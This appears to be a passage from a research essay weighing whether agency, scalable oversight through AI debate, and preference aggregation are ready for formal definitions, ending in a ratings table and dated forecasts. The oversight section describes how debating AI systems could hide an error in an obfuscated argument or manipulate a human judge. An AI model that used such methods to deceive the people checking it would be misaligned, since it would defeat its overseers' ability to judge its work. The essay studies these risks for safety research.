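*Agency*, or goal-directedness, means acting to bring something about. The definitions of "goal" from economics and neuroscience only partly agree, because information has a different value under each.

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. One can test this by using Pearl's method to replace only the mechanism that links actions to results, then checking whether the system's behavior changes.

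In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed instead to measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two levers and picks the left one, the only one that pays, 89% of the time. Guessing at random leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per choice. The best prediction that assumes the system pursues the payment leaves about 0.5 bits, so the system's score is the difference, about 0.5. The same calculation gives the capacity of a binary channel that flips 11% of its bits.

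A machine built to pull the left lever every time gets the highest possible score, 1 bit, because we can predict every choice by assuming it wants the payment. But it would keep pulling the left lever even if only the right one paid, so it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. Most people would probably agree with the causal definition here, which makes the case useful. An obvious fix is to average the score over environments with different payments. Someone could then try to prove that only systems that adapt score high on the fixed measure.

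People may agree less about a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But the engineers who designed the thermostat would soon change it, so the answer depends on whether they count as part of the system.

These two proposals can't count as independent discoveries, because MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both. Everitt also coauthored the definition of shutdown instructability, which uses the same kind of causal model. Much of the apparent agreement about which mathematics suits these problems therefore comes from one group's choice of tools.

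Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a related word, "intelligence", will ever have a single definition. One collection contains about 70 definitions, and Nguyen argues that, unlike "mass" or "charge" in physics, the word's meaning depends on context and changes as new systems appear. Nguyen suggests that people would argue less if they had separate words for separate aspects of intelligence, such as reasoning and efficiency. If agency is similar, researchers may make progress by defining its aspects separately. The ability to adapt and the predictability of choices could each have an exact definition, and neither would need to be the only correct account of agency.

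Researchers need a definition of "goal" to tell whether a model has hidden goals, but they have no obvious way to check a definition without already knowing which systems have goals.

### Overseeing work that people can't check

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving an AI system useful feedback on work that people couldn't do or check themselves. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, whose readers may not understand the science.

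In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one system gives a total for 1,024 numbers, and the other says it is wrong. The first must state a total for each half of the list, and the second chooses the half it disputes. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too. After ten rounds of this, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

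Complexity theorists had studied similar exchanges since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited time questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. With ideal debaters, a judge who does only a polynomial amount of work can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it needs. Adding cross-examination lets the judge settle a class of problems that is thought to be larger. These results make the mathematics of debate unusually well developed, but they don't show whether the formal game captures what people mean by good oversight.

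One difficulty is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a mistake that neither debater can find. If it has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, an honest opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one system divides a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, so the second can express doubt without finding the mistake. They proved that an honest system can win under certain conditions, including *stability*, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

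In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The sum makes this plausible, since doubling the length of the list adds only one round.

Nayebi showed that if people could always determine whether an arbitrary agent would ever misbehave, they could also solve Turing's halting problem. Therefore, no oversight method can certify every safe agent for all time, although checks over a limited period remain possible.

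*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what debate would still need to reward an AI system for what people really want: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. A list of missing steps like this could make Stent's test usable in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 theorem partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, but "good human input" is still vague.

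Scalable oversight is in clear demand. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, told Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely on some version of it, along with character training and monitoring. Researchers can also test a method without defining good oversight, by using questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't and counting how often the judge reaches the right answer. At least for questions with definite answers, this makes oversight more like telegraphy than translation, but the reverse is true for policy reports.

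### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky said aligning superintelligent AI is more or less beyond current human institutions, and that Irving indicated strong disagreement. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will work out a solution.

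Much of this disagreement is about whether oversight will be good enough, which is different from whether it is ready to be formalized. Someone could accept every theorem about debate and still expect the method to fail. Shannon's definition of capacity lasted even though engineers took more than forty years to find practical codes that came close to it.

The disagreement does affect whether the definition fits. In the example of the sum, the judge has to look up one number correctly, and the theorems similarly assume that the judge can answer the question that remains at the end. A pessimist who expects superhuman debaters to manipulate the judge could reasonably say that this assumption leaves out the hard part of the problem. An observer could check whether the two sides agree on this point by asking each which experimental result would count as a failure of oversight.

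### Combining many people's preferences

*Preference aggregation* means turning the preferences of many people into one choice. It has the oldest mathematics of the four problems. Ramon Llull described elections by pairwise majority votes in 1299, and the Marquis de Condorcet developed the idea again in 1785. In 1433 Nicholas of Cusa proposed giving options points according to their rank, and Jean-Charles de Borda did the same in 1770. People have found both of these rival rules more than once, so rediscovery doesn't show which is better.

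Suppose five people rank three possible chatbot answers, A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A. By majority vote, A beats each of the others 3–2. Under Borda's rule, an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If someone removes C, A wins under Borda's rule too, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

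In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some such fault. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

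Majority voting fails because it can be inconsistent. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2–1.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each person and of the group meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. This is close to a uniqueness theorem, but it doesn't determine the weights, which are what people mainly disagree about.

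AI developers have to use some rule, but they may not have chosen it deliberately. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the usual way of training a model on comparisons from a mixed group of people can amount to using Borda's rule, which is one of the rivals.

This problem has had independent proposals, available mathematics and cases that separate the rival rules for decades. In one sense its formalization has already succeeded, since researchers still use Arrow's conditions and know exactly what they imply. But "fair to everyone" still has no accepted definition, because people disagree about which choice is fair in those cases, and more theorems are unlikely to settle that. Some would give the five people A because a majority prefers it, and others would choose B because nobody ranks it last.

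### What the university courses show

The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto that runs from September to December, includes a week on scalable oversight and another on safety guarantees. Agency, power-seeking and corrigibility share one week with utility theory and causal models of incentives. Harvard's *AI Safety* (2025) requires students to know proofs, probability and information theory. The University of Pennsylvania's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) covers four topics, which are alignment, robustness, uncertainty and interpretability.

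A syllabus is probably better evidence of what alignment researchers study than of where tools exist. The Toronto schedule suggests that oversight has more developed tools than corrigibility or agency, but it doesn't list social choice, which has more theorems than any of those three. The courses also aren't independent evidence, since the Toronto page recommends lecture notes from Harvard and from Levine's course at Cornell.

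The Toronto course asks students to aim for a research project with a new contribution by the end of term. If many of them prove something new about debate and few do so about corrigibility, that would be better evidence of which problems the tools work on than the course's list of topics.

### Ratings

The table rates the signs as of December 2026.

| Sign | Corrigibility | Agency | Oversight | Combining preferences |
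|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | Weak: most start from the 2015 paper | Partial: economics and neuroscience are separate, but the causal proposals share authors | Partial: interactive proofs came separately, but the debate proposals share authors | Strong, but for rival rules |
| Available mathematics | Partial: decision theory and causal models, with no agreed choice | Partial: causal models and information theory | Strong: complexity theory, with a specific use | Strong: social choice theory |
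| Cases that separate definitions | Strong: the chatbot that switches itself off | Strong: the fixed lever machine | Partial: obfuscated arguments | Strong: the five people |
| Agreement about those cases | Weak: people disagree about seeking shutdown | Partial: clear for the lever, unclear for thermostats | Partial: clear only when answers are known | Weak: majorities against compromise |
| Demand with a test of success | Partial: shutdown tests exist, but are ambiguous | Weak: no test without the concept | Strong for questions with known answers | Weak: no agreed test |
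| Theorems that link or single out definitions | Weak: implications in one direction | Weak: partial agreement about goals | Partial: exact results for ideal debaters | Partial: Harsanyi's weights are open |
| Overall | Fairly low | Fairly low | Medium | Low for a single accepted rule |

In the overall ratings, agreement about cases and a test of success count for more than available mathematics, which most vague problems probably have. Combining preferences therefore has the lowest rating despite its theorems. Oversight has the highest, but only for questions with definite answers. These ratings are judgments, and a second person rating the problems separately might well disagree with several.

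### Predictions

Each of the following forecasts has a date and a probability, so people can score them with the squared penalty used for other forecasts.

- By the end of 2027, someone will publish a theorem that handles obfuscated arguments without a stability condition, or a proof that standard assumptions in complexity theory rule one out (60%). If neither appears, the mathematics of oversight is probably less ready than the table suggests, especially now that AI systems can search for proofs cheaply.
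- By the end of 2028, someone will prove the equivalence of two definitions of corrigibility from groups with no authors in common (15%). This would be strong evidence that the rating for corrigibility is too low.
- By the end of 2028, at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will report the same formal measure of goal-directedness when they release a model (10%). Widespread use of one measure would count against the suggestion that agency needs to be split.
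- By the end of 2029, at least two of those companies will publicly adopt the same explicit rule for combining users' preferences (7%). If they do, disagreement about cases is less of an obstacle than it appears.

Giving every forecast a probability of 50% would produce an average penalty of 0.25. If these four forecasts have a higher average penalty, there is little reason to trust the ratings behind them.
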